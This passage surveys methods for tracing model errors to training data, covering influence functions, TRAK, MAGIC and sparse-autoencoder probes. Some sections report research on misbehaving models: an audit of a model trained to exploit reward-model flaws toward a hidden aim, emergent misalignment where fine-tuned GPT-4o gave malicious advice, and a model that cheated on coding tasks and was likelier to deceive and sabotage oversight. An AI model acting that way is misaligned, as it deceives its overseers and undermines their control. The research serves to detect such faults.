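Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. For a training example $z$ and a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, they estimate the change in the test case's loss after the removal of $z$:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

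Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L(z)$ lists the slopes of the loss on training example $z$, one for each weight. After training, the slopes of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example means they no longer cancel, so the weights shift until the remaining slopes do. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large where it wouldn't. Multiplying by $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ converts the shift in the weights into a change in the test loss. A negative result means that removing the example would improve the prediction.

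Suppose a hospital predicts every patient's length of stay with a single number $\theta$, the average of ten past stays, and the loss is half the squared error. Nine of the patients stayed 4 days each and one stayed 14, so $\theta$ is 5. A new patient stays 3 days, which gives a loss of 2. The slope is 5 − 14 = −9 for the 14-day patient and 5 − 3 = 2 for the new one, and $H$ is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 14-day patient is

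$$\tfrac{1}{10} \times 2 \times 1 \times (-9) = -1.8$$

Without that patient, the average would be 4 and the loss 0.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is slightly off because it assumes the loss follows a straight line from the current average, when the loss is actually curved.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang used approximations that don't require computing the full matrix. The formula also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Even so, for a small network with about 2,600 parameters, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining.

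### Tracing an error to four children

Koh and Liang also deliberately created a gap in hospital records. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these children had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

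Inspecting the model's coefficients did not expose the fault, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and calculated how much each training patient had influenced that prediction. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital made the error worse, and the fourth reduced it. Calculating how small changes to these four records would affect the prediction pointed to the feature for being a child.

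The conditions were favourable because logistic regression suits the formula, the records identified the children, and only four patients provided information specific to children. Koh and Liang also report these scores for only one test child.

### Examples that were never collected

The error arose because 20 children were missing from the training data, and so had no scores. An investigator who saw only the scores might conclude that the three readmitted children were bad data and delete their records, even though those records were correct. To find the real cause, the investigator has to notice that the four highest-scoring patients are all children, that four children are very few among 20,000 patients, and that a readmission rate of three in four is implausible. The remedy is then to collect more children's records.

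The clue would have been weaker if Koh and Liang had removed all 24 children. The model would have had to predict a child's outcome from features the child shared with adults, and only adults would have had influence scores. An investigator might notice this and suspect that children were missing. Similarly, if a system fails to recognise a cow on a beach, the most influential training pictures might be empty beaches and boats at sea. These pictures are correctly labelled but are poor substitutes for pictures of cows on beaches, and a person has to work out that those are missing.

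Mislabelled examples are easier to find than missing ones because they are in the data. When Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of a set of emails, they found the errors faster by checking the most influential emails first than by checking at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) repeats the hospital experiment with a different kind of model, after removing readmitted patients in their forties. It describes the scores as a hint about how to change the make-up of the training data, which seems fair.

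Investigators can also score examples from outside the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes "add-one-in" influence, which reverses the sign of the formula to estimate the effect of adding an example. In the length-of-stay example, the estimated change in loss from adding a second patient who stayed 3 days is −0.4, and the true change is −0.35. A hospital could use such scores to choose between new sources of records, but only if it already had the records and they included the missing kind of patient.

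### Whether influence estimates are reliable in deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares influence estimates with the results of retraining in networks of different sizes. It reports the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the training examples in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For one test image of a handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.87 in a small network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.22 in ResNet-50. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 0.69 in a fairly small network to 0.36 in ResNet-50.

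The training settings also mattered. In a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted whether removing one of 1.2 million images could change a model measurably. When they trained the network for longer on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Some of the low correlations may therefore reflect a poor standard of comparison.

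Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates are accurate for something other than the effect of retraining from scratch. They found that most of the mismatch with retraining arose because the formula starts from the trained weights, includes a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and ignores the effect of further training. In effect, it estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished network to stop fitting one example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. For most of the networks they tested, the error in this estimate was at least ten times smaller than the mismatch with retraining.

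That may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But an investigator who wants to know whether different data would have prevented an error needs to know what retraining would do. This reply therefore makes the estimates easier to interpret, but not much better as evidence about the cause.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) instead criticised how researchers check the estimates. They repeated the flower experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of the network's depth or width. They also found that the usual shortcut for retraining, which continues from the trained weights, can move a network away from the loss minimum it had reached, so the resulting "true" effects may be wrong. But their own correlations fell sharply in larger networks, so the criticism does not show that the estimates work there.

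Randomness in training also makes errors harder to trace. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two later methods, TracIn and TRAK, gave inconsistent scores when the researchers shuffled the training data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose estimating how an example changes the distribution of outputs that repeated training could produce. An example might make a model's answers more variable without changing their average, which a score for its effect on the average would miss.

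### Later methods and their costs

TracIn, from 2020, avoids the Hessian by using checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training. At each checkpoint, it estimates how much a training step on one example would have reduced the test loss, and adds up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)$$

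Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The method requires one set of slopes for every example at every checkpoint.

A TracIn score can differ from the effect of removing an example. Suppose the length-of-stay program started with a prediction of 0 days, and TracIn used checkpoints where the prediction was 0 and 5 days, with a step size of 0.1. At 0, a step towards the 14-day patient also moves the prediction towards the new patient's 3 days, and contributes 0.1 × (−14) × (−3) = 4.2. At 5, a step towards the 14-day patient moves the prediction further from 3 days, and contributes −1.8. The total is 2.4, so TracIn rates the 14-day patient as helpful, although removing that patient would have improved the final prediction.

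Datamodels, introduced in 2022, rely on retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts an output from the examples in each subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. This measures the effect of the data directly, but it requires a huge number of training runs because a dataset of 50,000 examples has 50,000 coefficients to estimate.

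TRAK, from 2023, is designed to make the same kind of prediction with far fewer models. It calculates the slopes for every example in each of several trained models, then compresses them into short lists by random projection, which combines many numbers into a few while roughly preserving the similarities between lists. With $k$ models, $N$ training examples and $n$ test cases, it needs $k(N+n)$ sets of slopes.

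In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to influence functions but calculated them exactly. Their method works backwards through every step of a training run to find how the final output depends on the weight given to each training example. In practice this takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each test case. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC was faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian. For many test cases it becomes much slower than either, because the computation they need hardly increases with the number of test cases.

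### Accuracy against retraining in language models

Researchers usually compare data attribution methods by their linear datamodeling score. They retrain a model on random subsets of its data and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs.

Random seeds can make a good method look bad on this measure. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that noise from retraining lowers an ordinary correlation from its true value $\rho$ to

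$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. In their CIFAR-10 test $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would have scored only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. In their two language tasks $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, and a perfect method would have scored at least 0.85 even with one.

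In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and used it to compare four methods. They retrained the model 400 times and measured its loss on 50 test passages.

| Method | Part of training it uses | Datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments, each treated as uniform | 0.387 |
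| EK-FAC | Final weights, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final weights, with compressed slopes | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report similar success with Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. When they removed a random 1% of its fine-tuning data, MAGIC's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data. They kept the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, so these findings apply to one particular training run.

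Tracing errors to training examples is harder when a model is trained from scratch. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. In a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers inside the MAGIC calculation grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Limiting their growth gave usable numbers, but datamodeling scores of only 0.17 and 0.22, not significantly different from zero. MAGIC worked well over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, scoring 0.86 to 0.99.

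Even accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the method of adjusting the weights, the new ranking of individual blocks of text correlated with the old one at no more than 0.09. An investigator who removed the top-ranked blocks and retrained with a new seed could not rely on the predicted change. But the kinds of text with the strongest effects were the same from run to run. This is encouraging for tracing data gaps, because a gap usually concerns a kind of example.

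In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples contain what a model needed to learn. They trained language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. With the best method, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for the use of words like "himself". For facts it was at most 35%. A standard keyword search did better than every attribution method on "himself" but worse on facts.

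For models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France. Some of these sentences may have contributed, because a model that has often seen "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris". But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step in the calculation that gives short texts too much weight. An investigator who saw only the list would struggle to tell which sentences had contributed indirectly and which were there because of a flaw in the method.

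Attribution has had some practical success with harmful data. Quirke and colleagues describe a project that used their software to investigate emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model behave badly more generally. Removing the examples that attribution flagged reduced the behaviour at least as much as removing those flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text. Because the harmful examples were in the training data, the project did not test whether attribution can identify missing data.

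Outsiders often can't use the most accurate methods. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run, and companies that release a model's weights often release only the final ones. With only the final weights, outsiders can apply these methods only to further training they do themselves. Every method also needs the training data, which many companies keep secret.

### Faults that come from thousands of examples

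A model may learn a shortcut from thousands of ordinary examples. Suppose 10,000 X-rays from one hospital together raise a patient's pneumonia score by 30 percentage points. Each image contributes an average of 0.003 points, far too little to detect by retraining the model without it. Removing a single image may have even less effect, because the model can still learn the same rule from the other 9,999.

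Adding up individual scores does not solve this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) considers an output that is 1 if the training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. With all four groups present, removing any one of them changes nothing, so a leave-one-out method scores each at zero. The sum of the scores then predicts that removing groups 1 and 2 together has no effect, but removing both reduces the output to 0. Sums can also overestimate influence, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns that they can count near-duplicates too heavily.

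Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK found the correct document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught it, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. They attributed much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, although only a few words stated the fact. Using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. A keyword search also worked well because the invented facts had distinctive names, but a shortcut such as an X-ray's contrast has no name to search for.

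Some newer methods score groups of training examples and account for overlap between the examples in each group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that this approach predicted the effects of removing groups much better than earlier influence methods did in six combinations of dataset and model.

An investigator who suspects a group of training examples can test it more directly by removing the whole group and retraining. Lee and colleagues did this with four kinds of arithmetic text, starting from a partly trained model and using three random seeds for each. The model solved none of 200 test problems when they removed worked examples, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Removing simple arithmetic facts reduced the average to 126, and removing either of the other two kinds made little difference. The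 worked examples had the same format as the test, which may partly explain why removing them had such a large effect.

The order of the four kinds matched the order predicted from MAGIC's scores. With only four kinds, such a match would happen by chance one time in 24. Lee and colleagues also knew the kinds in advance, because they had written the arithmetic data. An investigator with an unexplained error would first have to decide which examples belong together.

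## Experiments that read a network's internal features

Researchers can also look for faults in training data by examining a network's internal activity. If a network relies on an X-ray machine's mark or a person's gender, something inside it must respond to that cue, and a person who finds the response may recognise the fault before it causes an error. Researchers have used tools for examining this activity to find several real faults in datasets, including some that nobody planted. But methods that require fewer resources have often done as well, and there are good reasons to expect the tools to miss faults that consist of missing data.

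### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence mentions a living room. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the predicted probability that the property is present. The network's own weights stay fixed. TCAV, described earlier, gets its concept vectors from a classifier like this.

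Training a probe requires labelled examples of a property, so researchers can only test for properties they have already thought of. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers developed it because a single unit in a network rarely has one clear meaning. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe it as a way of writing the activations $x$ as a sum:

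$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one feature, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature for this input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in $x$. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

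The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the autoencoder has features for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations from the first two features, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the third alone, because its strength of 5 is less than the combined 7 of the other two. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best strength is 4.95, because lowering it slightly from 5 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Real autoencoders make larger errors. In Marks's experiments, they left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody could interpret anything the network represented in that part.

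A person or a language model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what they have in common. Researchers can then set the feature's strength to zero, or add its direction to the activations (called steering), to test whether the network uses it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. It was a linear classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could label every training example correctly by recognising only gender.

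The repair method, called SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each feature matters to the classifier:

$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography $x$, so a large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They used these estimates to select 67 features and read the passages that activated each one. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 features to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

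The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct in the worst group | Answers matching gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
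| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used human judgement instead of giving it labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The procedure needed the sparse autoencoders because hardly any of the model's individual units were interpretable. Removing 55 units chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy to only 75.5%.

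The task may have been too easy, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler remedy. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. Much of SHIFT's success also came from features that respond to particular words. Removing only the ten features at the very start of the model gave 85.6% accuracy, while removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and 58.5% in the worst group.

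Deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, whereas a person who reads through 67 features might discover it. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers created the link with gender themselves. In a later online discussion, Marks doubts that interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation of this kind. Marks is impressed instead that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labelled data that separate it from the right answer. Marks also accepts that, because deleting words worked too, the experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems.

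A newer method does the same job with less computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's, and sometimes slightly better, with fewer features. The test used the same collection of biographies, so the result does not answer the objection about the task.

Another reason for caution is that Pythia-70M had learned from a broad collection of text before anyone trained the classifier. The model could therefore represent gender and profession separately, and only the small classifier on top of it had learned from the biased biographies. A network trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses could have fit its data without distinguishing gender from profession.

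### A blind audit of a language model

In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators tested whether investigators could find a planted behaviour without knowing what it was. The researchers trained a language model on documents that described flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

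Four teams looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all worked out its hidden aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The contest doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed, because no team had only the weights or only the data. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also reflect its own choices. Some evidence suggests that the data mattered a great deal. According to Marks, who helped run the audit, searching by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders, which suggests that people can understand training data without interpretability tools more easily than researchers had thought.

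The audit suited this kind of search because the cause of the behaviour was in the training data. An investigator who suspected a link to reward models could look for documents about them and read them. If a developer had instead left out every photograph of a cow on a beach, the investigator would have had no equivalent data to find.

### An internal sign of bad training data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on subjects such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models showed the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier, giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

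To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations. They measured the average strength of each feature on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features that had increased most. Then they steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour.

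The feature that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the behaviour.

The researchers then varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Malicious answers appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. A developer monitoring this feature could have noticed the problem before it appeared in the test results.

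The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests found that it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so in this case the feature indicated a real problem that the main test had missed. A warning like this might still be a false alarm for a model with 5% bad data, since such a model may never do any harm.

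The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved openly. They also ranked features by how much they increased on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well investigators could test a feature's effects without a known behaviour to look for. They also note that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which made its effects unusually easy to isolate.

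The internal feature also didn't identify which training examples caused the malicious answers, and a successful repair doesn't identify them either. When a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code was trained further on about 120 examples of secure code, almost all the malicious answers disappeared. A similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, even though a lack of good health advice hadn't caused the problem. An investigator who adds data and sees an error disappear therefore can't conclude that a lack of that data caused the error.

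Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this approach to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that people use to get around safety rules. Steering well-behaved models with a single feature made them misbehave in up to 62% of cases. To find where these features came from, the researchers searched a million web documents from an open training dataset and found many stories about villains and domination.

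This suggests that the fault comes from both the fine-tuning data and the much larger body of text from which the model first learned. However, a list of matching documents does not show that the model would have behaved better without them.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a network uses, classifiers built on their features should be less likely to learn accidental cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the activations directly.

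The researchers asked whether adding autoencoder probes to a developer's options would improve results. They imagined a developer who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures it on new examples. Comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single alternative would have been unfair, because some probe would probably do well by luck.

Having autoencoder probes as an option would not have improved the developer's results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance would have fallen slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average improvement when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples, or when they made one class as rare as 5%. When the researchers reversed up to half of the training labels, autoencoder probes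 did no better than logistic regression.

On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated sentences, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

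The researchers first suspected that the autoencoder probes were using spurious cues. They had another language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones, but on two tasks this raised the AUC on the new data by only 0.024 and 0.052. The larger problem was that even relevant features did not generalize. For example, one feature was described as "mentions of living rooms" but responded to them only in English.

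Some of the automatic descriptions of features were wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The features were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Nobody had planted this cue, and a detector trained on the collection could have learned to rely on full stops.

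Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known test of grammar. Many of the sentences it responded to were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Three large language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases. The true share of wrong labels may be lower, since language models make mistakes and an earlier check by people found 13% disagreement.

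Logistic regression also led to both discoveries. Most of the sentences on which it disagreed with the grammar labels were mislabelled. When the researchers applied the detector of AI-written text to 2.8 million words and word fragments from other sources, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder had a clear advantage only on the mislabelled sentences, where its single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels.

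### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a task with more practical importance, recognising requests for harmful help. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which contained new "jailbreaks", text meant to get around a model's safety rules. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes that used a few autoencoder features were near-perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

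Training the autoencoder on conversations, instead of only on web text, improved the single-feature probes significantly but did not close the gap. So an autoencoder's training data can be unrepresentative too.

During the same project, the team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Some harmless requests were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe therefore benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had prompted, so the comparison understates the autoencoder's usefulness. The team thinks it could have found the cue in other ways with more time.

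Marks objects that comparing probes' performance is a poor test of sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect autoencoder, which split the activations into clear concepts and left nothing out, might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. This seems right, and it matters for tracing data faults, where an investigator wants to learn which cue a model uses and doesn't need a better classifier. By that standard, finding the question marks and full stops counts in the autoencoders' favour, though a careful person might have spotted such simple punctuation cues by reading the data.

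The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority but to keep using them to investigate unexplained failures. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader described a broader change in which the team stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and began judging its methods by measurable tasks connected to safety (Nanda, 2025). One reason was work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

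Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of testing models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict what a model will do in new conditions. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none fully meets all three standards. They also call detecting spurious correlations "a significant challenge" for current methods.

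The paper contains arguments rather than new experiments. Its claim that autoencoders show promise when data are scarce or corrupted rests partly on an early version of Kantamneni's work. The fuller 2025 study found no average gain in either situation.

### When the tool shares the network's blind spot

Lee, Liu and colleagues use an example to show why gaps in training data are especially hard to detect by examining a network's internal features. Suppose that in a translation program's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The researchers find a unit that makes the program use masculine words. The unit might respond to doctors, which would mean the program is biased, or to men, which would mean it is working correctly. Every sentence in the training data fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers need a sentence about a female doctor or a man with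 another job, and the training data contain neither.

The same problem would arise with the tuberculosis X-rays. The images that most activated an internal feature might all show both diseased lungs and the old machine's mark, and a doctor who looked at them would naturally label the feature "tuberculosis". The network might also have formed a single feature for the disease and the mark, since nothing in training required it to separate them.

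Some experimental evidence suggests that networks need varied data to form features that people can read. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) studied networks that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels at random, so the researchers could control how many different levels each network practised on. Two researchers judged how many of eight features in each network had a clear and sensible meaning. The table gives averages over two networks for each number of levels.

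| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All these networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, but the one trained on only 100 levels failed more than a third of the new ones. An investigator would therefore most want to understand that network, but its features were much harder to interpret. They often focused on irrelevant background objects, and the network seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted.

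Finding that a network attends to the background suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which kinds of level were missing from the training data. The ratings were also subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis about diversity "highly unproven".

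Even in the best-trained network, a readable feature only partly explained how the network detected circular saws. The researchers edited the weights to stop the network from detecting saws, and the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found.

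Researchers can also misread a network because of the data they choose to inspect it with. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of individual units in BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it responded to sentences that began with a date and described an event. On sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking objects out of a pocket or briefcase.

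Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit, each of which looked convincing by itself. They found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units and 82% of those for random combinations of units, which had no special role in the network. For sentences chosen at random, the figure was only 14%. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network has a feature for it.

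BERT tends to give similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that most activate almost any internal feature are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of the language, so what those sentences have in common changes from one dataset to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to check every interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows similar advice by using a large, mixed collection of text. The top examples for each unit came from at least two parts of the collection, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

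The "living room" feature shows that sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find cleaner features than single units, can have the same problem. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers used a model's activations in conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to activations from web text.

An investigator can reduce the problem by inspecting a network with more varied examples than those it was trained on. Marks and colleagues did this by using passages from a broad collection of text to interpret the biased classifier's features. Doing the same is much harder for a hospital, which would need X-rays from machines and patients that its own collection lacks. With those images, the hospital could also run an external test.

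### Shortcuts inherited from pretrained models

Developers often add a small classifier for their own task to a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the classifier can inherit shortcuts from the foundation model.

Researchers built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The detector's data combined 2,597 older X-rays from the NIH, all without COVID-19, with 535 images from an online collection that included patients with and without the disease. Its overall accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the online collection was only 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients there who did not have it.

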